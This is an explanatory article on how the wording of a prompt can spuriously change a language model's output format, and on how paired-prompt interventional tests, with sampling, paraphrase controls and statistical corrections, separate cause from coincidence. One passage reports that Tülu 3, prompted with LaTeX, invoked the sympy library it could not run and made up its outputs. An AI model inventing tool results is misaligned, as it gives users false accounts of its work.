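# Spurious links between instruction phrasing and output format in language models, and how interventional tests detect them

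## When does the wording of an instruction change the format of the answer, and when is that link spurious?

Two requests that ask a large language model for the same thing in different words can get answers in different formats, such as a bulleted list and a paragraph, or worked steps and a bare result. Often the person chose the words to get a particular format. In other cases, the wording changes the format by accident, because the training data contained an unintended pattern. Researchers call these accidental links spurious, and look for them by changing one feature of a request and checking whether the format of the answer changes.

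*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Tülu 3, an open model that the research institute Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with its training data. Asked in English how many planets the solar system has, the model gave the number, the names of all eight and a remark about Pluto. Asked the same question in Malay, it gave only the number, in one short sentence. The Malay question contains no request for brevity, and a Malay speaker has as much use for the names of the planets as anyone else. The finding does not rest on this pair alone, because Murray and colleagues translated a whole set of short questions and counted the short answers in each language.

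*Instruction phrasing* is the wording, syntax, register (how formal or casual it sounds) and markup of a request, as distinct from what it asks for. *Output format* covers whether the answer uses lists, code or prose, its length and register, whether it shows worked steps, and its markdown, a light notation in which asterisks make text bold and hash signs make headings. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) counted six markdown elements in the answers of 2024 models: bold, italics, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks. A *cue* is a feature of the phrasing that may trigger a format. The language of a request is one cue, and translation changes every word at once. Most of the cues that researchers study are far smaller, such as a heading that reads "Context:" or a pair of dollar signs around a number.

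Anthropic treats the effect as ordinary. Its guide *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other current models, advises matching the style of a prompt to the style one wants back. It says that the formatting of the prompt "might influence" the style of the response, and that removing markdown from the prompt "can reduce the volume of markdown in the output". The wording is cautious and the guide gives no figures, but the advice comes from the company that trains the models and applies to its newest ones, so the effect has evidently not disappeared with scale.

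### Requested, inferred or accidental

When a user writes "answer in a table", the wording should change the format, and current models mostly comply. Anthropic suggests only that such requests name the desired form (flowing paragraphs of prose) rather than the unwanted one (no markdown). But an explicit format request can also change the content of an answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) looked at stable defaults, which are unusual answers that a model gives repeatedly, such as gouda when asked to name a cheese. Asking for JSON, a data notation that programs read, significantly shifted the answers for 76 of 144 such defaults, while false positives would explain roughly 10%. A user who asks for JSON presumably wants the same answer in a different format, so this effect on content is unwarranted.

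In other cases, a model can reasonably infer the format from the wording. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who types only "yooooooooo". The approved reply is "Yo! What's up?", and OpenAI classes a polite offer of help as too formal. The same document calls for shorter answers to chat and simple factual questions, longer answers on complicated topics, and markdown unless someone specifies otherwise. (These details come from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI revised on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.) A later OpenAI essay, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), explains that users may steer tone and style implicitly, but only an explicit instruction may override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, so casual wording may make an answer more casual but should not change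 its facts.

Some cues that change the format have no bearing on the task. Murray and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a few lines of everyday advice, such as "if it's sunny, go for a walk" and "if it's raining, stay inside and read", with similar lines for clouds and snow. The model replied with a Python program that branched on the weather. They guess that the repeated "if" triggered the code, though they could not observe the trigger directly. Some cues of this kind do no harm. When a prompt to Tülu 3 contains the exact phrase "Write a Python function", the model tends to skip the line of introduction it would otherwise put before the code. Many users would prefer that, but the link is still spurious, because asking for the same function in other words gives the model no more reason to add an introduction.

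It is not always clear whether a link between wording and format is a reasonable inference or an accident. Anthropic warns that the question "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" will sometimes get a list of suggestions, even when the user hoped for edited code. Sensible people could disagree about whether this is a fair reading of "suggest" or gives one verb too much weight. It helps to ask whether the writer could plausibly have meant the wording to indicate what kind of answer they wanted. Testing the model can't settle that question, because it requires a judgement about the task and the person.

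### Where a format comes from

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training by *next-token prediction* adjusts the model to assign high probability to the token that came next in a text. To write an answer, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. This process produces the format as well as the content. An answer that opens with "1." is likely to continue as a numbered list, and one that opens with a bare "Yes" is less likely to include a worked solution. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which model had written an answer. For chat models, it was right around half the time from the first token alone, so a good part of a model's style is already present at the start of its answer.

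*Sampling* is the step that picks the token, usually by a weighted random draw. *Temperature* controls how far the draw favours the likeliest candidates. If the model gives candidate i a score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose an answer can open only with "The", which has a score of 2, or "1.", which has a score of 1. The answer opens with "1." 27% of the time at temperature 1, 12% of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost never near temperature zero. The same prompt can therefore produce different formats on different runs, so one answer per prompt is weak evidence. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to a simple question with fiction. In the examples that Murray and colleagues examined, this happened about 8% of the time at temperature 1, so a tester who ran each prompt once would usually have missed it.

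A model that has only learned to predict large amounts of general text is a base model, and it tends to continue a request rather than answer it. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, commonly in stages:

- In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model trains on example requests paired with example answers, again by predicting the answer token by token. Tülu 3's collection holds about 940,000 prompts.
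- In *preference training*, each request comes with a better and a worse answer, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Tülu 3's developers used a method named direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For Tülu 3 the grader was a check of correctness, as with the final result of a mathematics problem, which gives the method its name: reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

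Markdown habits seem to come largely from post-training. Sun and colleagues replaced everything except the markdown in model outputs with filler, then tested whether the classifier could identify the model. With four models to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 77.7% of the time for post-trained models and 38.5% for their base versions, probably because base models mostly write plain text. The gap is wide, though the comparison is a little unfair because the base models were continuing web pages while the others answered chat prompts.

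### Two meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers mean different things by "spurious", and the two meanings differ in whether the cue has any effect.

In the statistical sense, a link between a cue and a format is spurious, or a *coincidental association*, if the two occur together in records but changing the cue would not change the format. Suppose that in a company's chat logs, messages typed without capital letters get code blocks more often than other messages. This may be because the company's programmers like to type in lower case and also ask for code. The type of task is then a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both the phrasing and the format. If restoring the capitals leaves the rate of code blocks unchanged, the casing did not affect the format.

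In machine learning, a *learned spurious link* is a real effect of a cue on format that the model picked up from an accidental pattern in its training data and that the task does not warrant. Murray and colleagues found what looks like one in Tülu 3. They took 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models, and rewrote them in the style of the data-extraction exercises in Tülu 3's training set, with sections such as "Context:" and "You will be shown". The rewritten questions did not request any particular form of answer, but Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average and often gave a single word instead of showing its working. Qwen2-7B, a model from a different developer, changed the length of its answers only slightly, so the new style is not a general request for brevity that any model would pick up.

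The original question in this experiment is the *control prompt*, in which the cue stays as it was. The restyled question is the *intervened prompt*, in which the tester has changed the cue and tried to hold everything else fixed. Causal notation makes the contrast between the meanings compact. Write P(format | cue) for how often a format appears in records that contain the cue, and P(format | do(cue)) for how often it appears when a tester puts the cue there. A coincidental association has

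P(format | cue) ≠ P(format | no cue), but P(format | do(cue)) = P(format | do(no cue)).

For a learned spurious link, the two quantities with "do" differ.

The same experimental result therefore counts against one meaning of "spurious" and in favour of the other. If changing the cue changes the format by more than repeated runs or an arbitrary rewording would, then the cue is a cause in that model and the link is not a coincidence, although a confounder may still have inflated the association in the logs. But this is only the first piece of evidence for a learned spurious link, because the link must also be unwarranted and have come from the training data. A test that swapped "yooooooooo" for "Hello." would presumably find a large effect on register in any model that followed OpenAI's specification, and OpenAI would call that effect correct. Nor can a prompt test show that a link came from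 the training data. Murray and colleagues describe the evidence that ties the restyled logic questions to the extraction exercises as a correlation, and for other behaviours they retrain on altered data to establish causes.

### Why it matters

The plainest reason to care about spurious links is that they undermine user trust. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct result. This error is in content rather than format, but it depends on wording in the same way. In twenty runs each, Murray and colleagues got a "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it the case that 2+5=7?". A user who gets the wrong answer to the first version has little reason to rely on the model for anything harder.

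These format changes can also affect benchmark scores. On the restyled logic questions, Tülu 3 stopped writing out its reasoning and its accuracy fell by 14%. Someone who saw only the score would take the drop for weaker reasoning. In another test, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX, a markup for formulas, to mathematics problems without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of sympy, a Python library for algebra, rose by half. The model couldn't run the library, so it made up the outputs, often incorrectly, and accuracy fell again.

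A tester also can't avoid this problem by using one layout for every model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared markdown, tables, plain text and prose as prompt layouts and found none uniformly good or bad, since the layout that worked best for one model worked worst for another. Some of the variation reflected how readily a model declined to answer rather than how well it understood the prompt. With markdown in very long prompts, three in four of Claude Sonnet 5's incorrect answers on a recall test were statements that the information was insufficient.

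Such findings are useful to developers mainly as evidence about training. Post-training data combines many collections built for different purposes, and nobody may have checked the combined data for accidental patterns. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways elsewhere. Ordinary testing on familiar prompts will not expose this, because the right and wrong reasons lead to the same answer there. Changing the wording can expose it by making them lead to different answers. Even Tülu 3's missing introduction before Python code, which is harmless to the user, is a sign that training attached a habit to one exact phrase.

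## How does a paired-prompt test separate cause from coincidence?

A company can use its chat logs to study whether wording changes the format of its model's answers, but its conclusion can be badly wrong. It would sort the logged prompts by wording and count how often each kind received a list. An invented example shows how this count can mislead.

Suppose the log holds 500 prompts in structured wording (labelled parts, full sentences) and 500 in conversational wording. Some ask how to do something, and the rest ask for an opinion. The model answers 80% of how-to prompts and 10% of opinion prompts with a list, whatever the wording. But people asking how to do something tend to use structured wording, so the structured half of the log contains more how-to prompts.

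| Wording | How-to prompts | Opinion prompts | Lists if wording has no effect | Lists if structured wording adds 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 400 | 100 | 330 (66%) | 405 (81%) |
| Conversational | 100 | 400 | 120 (24%) | 120 (24%) |

Even when wording has no effect, the log shows a gap of 42 points, 66% against 24%. Rewriting all 1,000 prompts in either style would not change the format of the answers. In the last column, structured wording adds 15 points within each task, raising how-to answers from 80% to 95% and opinion answers from 10% to 25%. The gap in the log is then 57 points, almost four times the true effect.

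The mix of tasks can also hide an effect. Suppose wording still has a 15-point effect, but how-to prompts make up 200 of the 500 structured prompts and 307 of the 500 conversational ones. Lists would then appear in 53% of answers to both, and the analyst would conclude that wording doesn't matter.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, demonstrates both errors with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, even though swapping it for "sushi" would not change the sentiment. Conversely, if half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews use negation, neither "not" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment on its own, even though changing either one can reverse it.

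### The causal diagram

The invented example has three causal arrows:

- task type → phrasing
- task type → format
- phrasing → format

An arrow means that changing the thing on the left can change the thing on the right. The tester wants to know whether the last arrow, from phrasing to format, exists. In a log, phrasing and format are also linked through task type, so a simple count of how often they occur together combines that link with any direct effect.

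The notation from causal inference makes the difference exact. Writing t for the type of task, the share of lists among logged structured prompts is

P(list | structured) = Σ_t P(list | structured, t) × P(t | structured).

If somebody put every request into structured wording, the share would be

P(list | do(structured)) = Σ_t P(list | structured, t) × P(t).

The logged rate and the rate under intervention average the same per-task rates with different weights. The logged rate weights each task by how common it is among structured prompts, while the rate under intervention weights it by how common it is overall. With the 15-point effect, the logged rate is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 81%, and the rate under intervention is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 60%. For conversational wording, the rates are 24% in the log and 45% under intervention, so the gap under intervention equals the 15-point effect.

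An analyst could therefore get the right answer from the log by comparing prompts of the same task type, if task type were the only confounder. Real logs will have others. Users' profession, native language and familiarity with chatbots plausibly affect both how they write and what they ask for, and most logs record none of these.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a French study of the next link in the chain, from format to user approval, illustrates the difficulty. It analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a government-run site where people compare two anonymous answers. When list use was the only feature analysed, a one-standard-deviation difference in it was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. Adding the other four formatting features reduced the figure to 6.6%, and adding length and language features reduced it to 1.7%, which was no longer statistically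 significant. The later estimates are presumably closer to the truth, but the data can't show whether every confounder has been included. The study therefore doesn't claim that presentation caused the votes.

### Why a tester can intervene directly

The tester can change a prompt's wording and run the model again instead of reconstructing what would have happened under different wording.

A paired-prompt test works because the tester, rather than the task, determines the phrasing. Every task gets both wordings, so neither the task type nor any unknown confounder can influence which wording is used. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) relies on the same argument in an experiment that told a model to assume mastery of a chosen mathematical concept. The procedure chose the concept without regard to the problem's difficulty, so difficulty could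 not confound the result, whatever the added sentence did inside the model. However, if the added text also directly activates a second concept, the measured effect mixes the two, and the same limitation applies to tests of wording.

Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a language model can answer the same question again from the same starting point, whereas people can't completely forget their previous thoughts and doctors can't undo a treatment. A doctor never sees how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. With a language model, each task can serve as its own control, provided that each run starts a new conversation.

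The model has to stay fixed too. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable answers when the prompt didn't ask for them. A tester who ran all the control prompts before such an update and all the intervened prompts after it would attribute the change to the cue. It is safer to specify a dated version of the model and run the two conditions in mixed order.

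### Choosing the cue and writing the pairs

Before looking at any answers, the tester writes down one cue and the format it is expected to produce. "Structured wording" is too broad a cue because it combines labels, full sentences and formal vocabulary. The rest of this section uses a claim specific enough to test, that putting the label "Task:" before the request makes a list more likely.

*Green Shielding* (2026), which tested variations in how users phrase their prompts, separates changes in content, in the structure of the request, and in tone. A test of phrasing needs to change structure or tone while keeping the content the same. The paper avoided factors that exist only when something else is present, such as how confidently a user states a mistaken belief, because a prompt can't vary that confidence without including the belief. Some other factors that had seemed plausible were hard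 to isolate in practice.

Next the tester needs a sample of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Any average effect describes that population, so the sample should resemble the requests the model receives in real use. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, drew 300 open-ended questions from a collection based on real conversations to compare the answers of 18 models. They removed explicit constraints such as "write in bullet points", because these would themselves have made the answers alike. They also took equal numbers from six categories of question, which helps in comparing categories, but a tester who wants the average effect in real use would have to reweight the results by how common each category is.

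The tester then writes a control prompt and an intervened prompt for each task. The cleanest intervention inserts or deletes a fixed string and changes nothing else, so "How do I descale a kettle?" becomes "Task: How do I descale a kettle?" *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting evidence, used a similar method to vary the stakes. It kept the evidence document identical and changed only the sentence around it, from a request about personal study notes to one about an emergency department's protocol.

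Changing a cue such as formality means rewriting the whole sentence. Testers often ask another language model to do this and to change only that one attribute, but the model tends to tidy up other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how much this can affect results from *reward models*, which score answers during training. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews so that they didn't begin with one. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for an effect of removing the opening vowel.

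They fixed this by rewriting everything twice. They had GPT-4o turn the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, then compared the two rewrites. Both had clean spelling and scored −5.6, so the apparent effect was gone. The same approach should work for prompts, with the twice-rewritten version as the control. It assumes that the rewriting model makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and that these changes add to the outcome without interacting with the cue. It would fail if, for example, making a prompt formal lengthened it and making it casual again did not shorten it.

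Before running the test, someone should check that the two versions of each prompt still make the same request. A formal rewrite of "what's the deal with tariffs?" might begin "Please provide an overview of", and "overview" is arguably a request for a particular kind of answer. The checker should reject such pairs without having seen the answers, so that the outcome can't influence which pairs remain. The test also needs a paraphrase of each prompt with a similar amount of rewording, to check whether any change of that size would have the same effect.

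### Drawing several answers

Because the program samples each answer at random, a single pair of answers may differ by chance. The tester therefore draws K answers to each version and uses the share that contain a list. Miller gives the variance of the resulting average over n questions as

(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n,

where x is a question's true average score and σ² is the variance of the answers to one question. Extra answers shrink only the second term. In Miller's worked example, where the questions' true averages spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one answer to two cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. After that, only more tasks will help.

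Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, before a comparison of their separate averages reaches significance with one answer per problem. Pairing the results by problem or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. One model's answers to two wordings of a request probably have even more in common than two models' answers to the same problem, so a prompt tester should gain at least as much from pairing.

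The tester should use the temperature that users get. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but it can also hide or exaggerate a cue's effect on format, and Miller advises against it unless temperature zero is what one wants to study. In the earlier example, an answer opens with either "The" (score 2) or "1." (score 1). If the cue raises the score of "1." to 1.5, the share of answers that open with "1." rises from 27% to 38% at temperature 1, but at temperature zero both versions always open with "The" and the effect doesn't show. If the cue raises the score to 2.1, the share rises from 27% to 52% at temperature 1 and from 0% to 100% at temperature zero.

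### Measuring format

Format is easier to measure than most properties of text, because much of it leaves visible marks. Zilinskas and colleagues counted a heading wherever a line began with one to six hash signs and a space, and a list item wherever a line began with a hyphen, asterisk, plus sign or correctly formatted number. They identified bold text by the double asterisks around it and code blocks by their pairs of fence markers. They also removed the model's hidden reasoning. Rules like these are quick to run and give consistent results, but they make systematic mistakes. For example, Python comments also begin with a hash sign, so a program that counts headings should strip out the code first.

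A good measure distinguishes whether a feature appears from how much of it there is. Qiu and colleagues recorded both for lists, and the two can change independently. For example, a cue might make existing lists longer without making lists more common. Their results also suggest that such counts match what readers notice. When people rated how similar two answers were in form, agreement on the use of lists best predicted their ratings (a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect), followed by list density (0.55) and answer length (0.41).

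By contrast, researchers often compare answers using *embeddings*, which are numerical summaries of text, but embedding similarity is nearly useless for comparing form. Its correlation with the raters' judgements of form was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. In one case, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave their similarity in form the lowest score on a five-point scale. A tester who used embeddings to compare control and intervened answers could miss a complete change from prose to bullet points.

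Other properties, such as formality or worked steps written in ordinary sentences, are hard for a program to detect because they have no reliable marker in the text. For these the tester needs a judge, either a person or another language model. Yang, Shi and colleagues used short programs to check some requirements and a language model to check others. In a sample of the model's verdicts, 95.6% agreed with human ones.

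The judge should see the answer without the prompt and without knowing which version of the prompt produced it. A judge that sees "Task:" at the top of the prompt may rate the answer as more structured than it is. Murray and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked a model to describe what was wrong with a response. If the judge could see the definition of the failure, it tended to repeat that definition ("didn't follow instructions"), so they used a first judge that saw only the response.

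### Computing the effect

For each task i, the tester subtracts the share of lists in the control answers from the share in the intervened answers. Call the result d_i. The estimated effect of the cue is the mean of these differences, D = (1/n) Σ_i d_i. Its standard error is

SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the d_i, and a 95% confidence interval runs from D − 1.96 × SE to D + 1.96 × SE. Suppose 200 tasks give a mean difference of 15 points with a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is 2.8 points and the interval runs from about 9 to 21 points, which excludes zero comfortably. It would be a mistake to treat ten answers to each of 200 prompts as 2,000 independent observations, since answers to the same prompt resemble one another and the interval would come out too narrow.

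The same mistake can occur at the level of tasks. If the tester makes five pairs by rewording one question, the pairs form a cluster and carry less information than pairs made from five separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by *resampling* whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. Resampling means redrawing the data at random many times to see how much the estimate varies. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for clusters roughly tripled the standard error.

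It helps to estimate beforehand how many tasks the test needs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a calculator for this, but the usual approximation can be done by hand. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the 5% level requires about (2.8 × s / δ)² tasks, where s is the standard deviation. If s is 40 points, detecting an effect of 15 points takes 56 tasks, but detecting an effect of 5 points takes about 500. A small test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a cue has no effect.

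Testers usually try more than one cue or format, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one, even if no cue has any effect. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 12 tests and so required a p-value below about 0.004. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold at each step, which gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false positives but limits their expected share of the reported findings, which suits a broad search for cues that testers will check again.

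These corrections work only if the count includes every test. *evalci* applies its correction to all pairwise comparisons by default, not just those a user might prefer to report. For a prompt test, this means counting the format measures that didn't change as well as those that did.

### Adding a cue and removing it

A tester can add "Task:" to prompts that lack it, or delete it from prompts that have it. The two tests can give different results because they start from different prompts.

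In the invented log, suppose structured wording adds 15 points to how-to answers, as before, but 40 points to opinion answers. Of the 500 structured prompts, 400 are how-to and 100 ask for opinions, so removing the structure lowers the rate of lists by (400 × 15 + 100 × 40) / 500 = 20 points. The 500 conversational prompts have the reverse mix, so adding structure raises the rate by (100 × 15 + 400 × 40) / 500 = 35 points. The average effect over the whole log is 27.5 points. Statisticians call the removal figure the average treatment effect on the treated and the addition figure the average treatment effect on the untreated. Reber and colleagues estimate the two separately and warn that there is no general reason to expect them to agree.

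Whether to measure the effect of removing a cue or of adding one depends on the decision. A company considering dropping "Task:" from its prompt templates needs to know the effect of removing it from the prompts those templates produce, while a company considering introducing the label needs to know the effect of adding it. Murray and colleagues mostly added cues, for instance by putting LaTeX into mathematics problems that had none. This was a sensible way to test whether a cue could trigger a behaviour outside the data it came from, but it doesn't measure how much of the formatting in everyday use is due to the cue.

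Removing a cue cleanly is usually harder than adding one. A tester can insert a label in front of a request, but deleting the phrase "Write a Python function" removes the request itself, so the tester has to reword it, and the new wording may also be a cue.

### Crossed designs

An average effect of 15 points could mean 15 points everywhere, or 30 points in half the tasks and nothing in the rest. To find out, the tester varies two things at once and runs every combination. This is a *crossed* or *factorial* design. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crossed three levels each of format, persona and urgency, which made 27 conditions. For two factors, the *interaction* is

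I = Y_both − (Y_base + Δ_1 + Δ_2),

where Y_base is the result with neither change, Y_both is the result with both, and Δ_1 and Δ_2 are the effects of each change made alone. If I is zero, the two effects simply add up.

Testing the cue in several task domains shows whether a link is general. If "Task:" produces lists in cooking, law and poetry alike, the link is broad. If the effect appears only in coding questions, it may be narrower, and perhaps reasonable. The answer can depend on the scale. In the invented log, structured wording adds 15 points in both tasks, so the interaction is zero in percentage points. But the odds increase by a factor of 4.75 when the rate goes from 80% to 95%, and by a factor of only 3 when it goes from 10% to 25%. The tester should pick one scale in advance. Percentage points are easier to relate to what users will see.

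Testing the cue alongside an explicit format instruction shows how strong the link is. Suppose adding the label "Task:" raises the share of lists from 45% to 60% when the prompt doesn't mention format. The tester then repeats the comparison with "Answer in plain paragraphs" at the end of both versions. If lists almost disappear from both, the cue only shifts a default, and a user can override it in one sentence. If their share falls to 2% without the label but only to 12% with it, the cue is interfering with the user's instruction. Most people would call that a fault, even if they had no opinion about the default.

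Testing every combination of cues quickly becomes impractical, because 15 cues that can each be present or absent make 32,768 combinations. *TCARD* (2026) reduces the number by including exactly three of 15 components in each prompt and choosing a nearly balanced subset of those combinations. In its test on school mathematics problems, it ran 21 of the 455 possible prompts. A tester could screen format cues in the same way, but 21 prompts are too few to separate the 105 possible interactions between pairs of cues, so any promising result would need a paired test afterwards.

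### Requests that leave the format open

Weak cues probably have the most influence when the request barely specifies the format. A model could reasonably answer "Explain how glaciers move" with three paragraphs, a numbered sequence or a single sentence. If nothing relevant determines which one it produces, an irrelevant feature may.

McMilin (2022), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, tested this idea on pronouns. Models from BERT to GPT-3.5 had to fill the gap in sentences like "In 1921, _ was a child", where the year carries no information about gender. In many of the models, the probability of "he" or "she" shifted with the year. McMilin's explanation is that gender affected people's access to resources, and so their place in the written record, more in some periods than in others. In a simulation, this kind of bias barely affected predictions when the input determined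 the answer, but affected them strongly when it didn't. McMilin describes features like the year as a "method of last resort", and suggests that the first words of a text are especially likely to be underdetermined. The first words of an answer also settle much of its format, although McMilin did not measure format.

Yang, Shi and colleagues tested this more directly with prompts that stated some requirements and left out others. When a prompt didn't mention a format requirement, models still met it at least 98% of the time in 70.7% of cases, compared with 41.1% for unstated requirements of all kinds. But the rate at which models met a requirement varied more across prompts when it was unstated, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the contrast was sharper,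 at 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones.

A tester looking for weak cues should therefore include many requests that don't specify a format, and should say so when reporting the result, because the effect will usually be smaller for users who specify the format they want.

### What remains a matter of judgement

If the interval excludes zero and the matched paraphrase has no comparable effect, the cue changes the format in that version of the model on tasks like those in the sample. The paired design requires no assumptions about what happens inside the model, and for the same reason it can't show whether the link came from the training data.

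The size of an effect also doesn't show whether it is warranted. Yang, Levy and colleagues state that their tests measure sensitivity, not appropriateness, since a model should sometimes respond to a patient's sex, for example. Eisenstein goes further, arguing that nobody can define spuriousness meaningfully without domain knowledge. In the toy reviews, inserting "not" and replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" both reverse the sentiment, and an intervention would register the two effects in the same way. We accept both because we know what the words mean, but we have no similar reference for judging whether "Task:" should produce a bulleted list.

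## How do testers know that any rewording would not have had the same effect?

Suppose a tester adds the label "Task:" to 200 requests, and 30 of the answers switch between prose and a list. The label itself may have caused the switches, but so may the added length or the colon near the start, and some models react to almost any change of wording. If an unrelated rewording would also have switched about 30 answers, the test shows that the model is unstable but very little about the label. The tester therefore needs to know how often the format changes when only incidental wording changes.

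### General sensitivity to wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied the layout of prompts without changing the words. They changed the capitals in labels such as "Passage", the punctuation after the label, the spacing between parts and the style of numbering. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled 10 layouts and computed the *spread*, which is the accuracy under the best layout minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest difference, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Neither a larger model nor instruction tuning removed the effect. The prompts also contained solved examples, which are another source of sensitivity. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between such examples could shift accuracy by 30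 points.

Larger models are now much less sensitive to layout. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied the same features while comparing methods for making models more robust. On 10 tasks, the mean spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

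Scale has helped less with typos than with extra characters around the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and recorded how much accuracy each model lost under the worst change of each kind. With extra characters around the prompt, such as spaces and quotation marks, GPT-5 lost 0.8 points, Claude 1.9 and Llama 3.1 8B 21.6. Changes inside and between words, such as typos and missing spaces, lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 9.3 points and Claude's by 6.5, about as much as they lowered the open models'. With paraphrases, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points and Claude only 0.4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look worse. Because two leading models from the same year differed so much on paraphrases, a tester can't use one model's general sensitivity to rewording as an estimate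 of another's.

Some of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 a set of school science questions in 12 prompt templates. When they scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When a second model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. They conclude that models are more robust than researchers had believed.

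That is reassuring about accuracy, but it is little evidence about format. A judge gives steady scores partly because it ignores how an answer is written, which is what a format tester wants to measure. Wording also affected some answers in a way that no scoring rule explains. When people graded a sample from six benchmarks, they found that 27% of questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others. The models always picked the likeliest token, so random sampling can't explain those differences.

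*POSIX* (2024), which proposed an index of prompt sensitivity, found that changing the template affected models most on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrasing nearly always affected them most on open-ended requests. Format tests mostly use open-ended requests, so a paraphrase is probably the most demanding comparison available. Almost all of this research measures accuracy, but Sclar and colleagues point out that one could instead compute the spread in text length or formality. Format testers have to do something similar.

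### Every edit changes several things

Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* that this difficulty is inherent in every test that edits a prompt. A tester can change a patient's gender or the formality of a request only by changing words, and the new words differ from the old ones in other ways too. They may be rarer or longer, or fit the sentence differently. Each edit is therefore a *compound treatment*, which combines the variable of interest with the particular wording used to express it.

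Epidemiologists have a name for the assumption that this breaks. *Treatment variation irrelevance* holds when a treatment comes in several versions and all of them produce the same outcome. Write Y(a, k) for the outcome when the variable has the value a and the tester expresses it in wording k. The assumption is then

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for any two wordings k and k′.

A tester can make a request formal by beginning it with "Could you kindly explain" or with "Please provide an explanation of". If the second opening produces more lists than the first, the effect of formality on lists depends on which formal wording the tester chose.

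This objection has less force against a narrow claim. Yang and colleagues accept that an edit is well defined as a change of tokens, so a tester who claims only that the string "Task:" makes lists more likely has a well-defined treatment. The objection has more force when the tester explains the result, for instance by saying that the model treats labelled requests as exercises, because the colon or the extra length might have caused it instead. Even the narrow claim would be of little interest if "Hello:" had the same effect.

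Edits that weren't designed as experiments change even more things at once. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied about 20,000 comparisons from programs that automatically revise prompts to raise accuracy. A single revision often added instructions, examples and structure. Gong and Wen adjusted for the state of the prompt before each revision, but still describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

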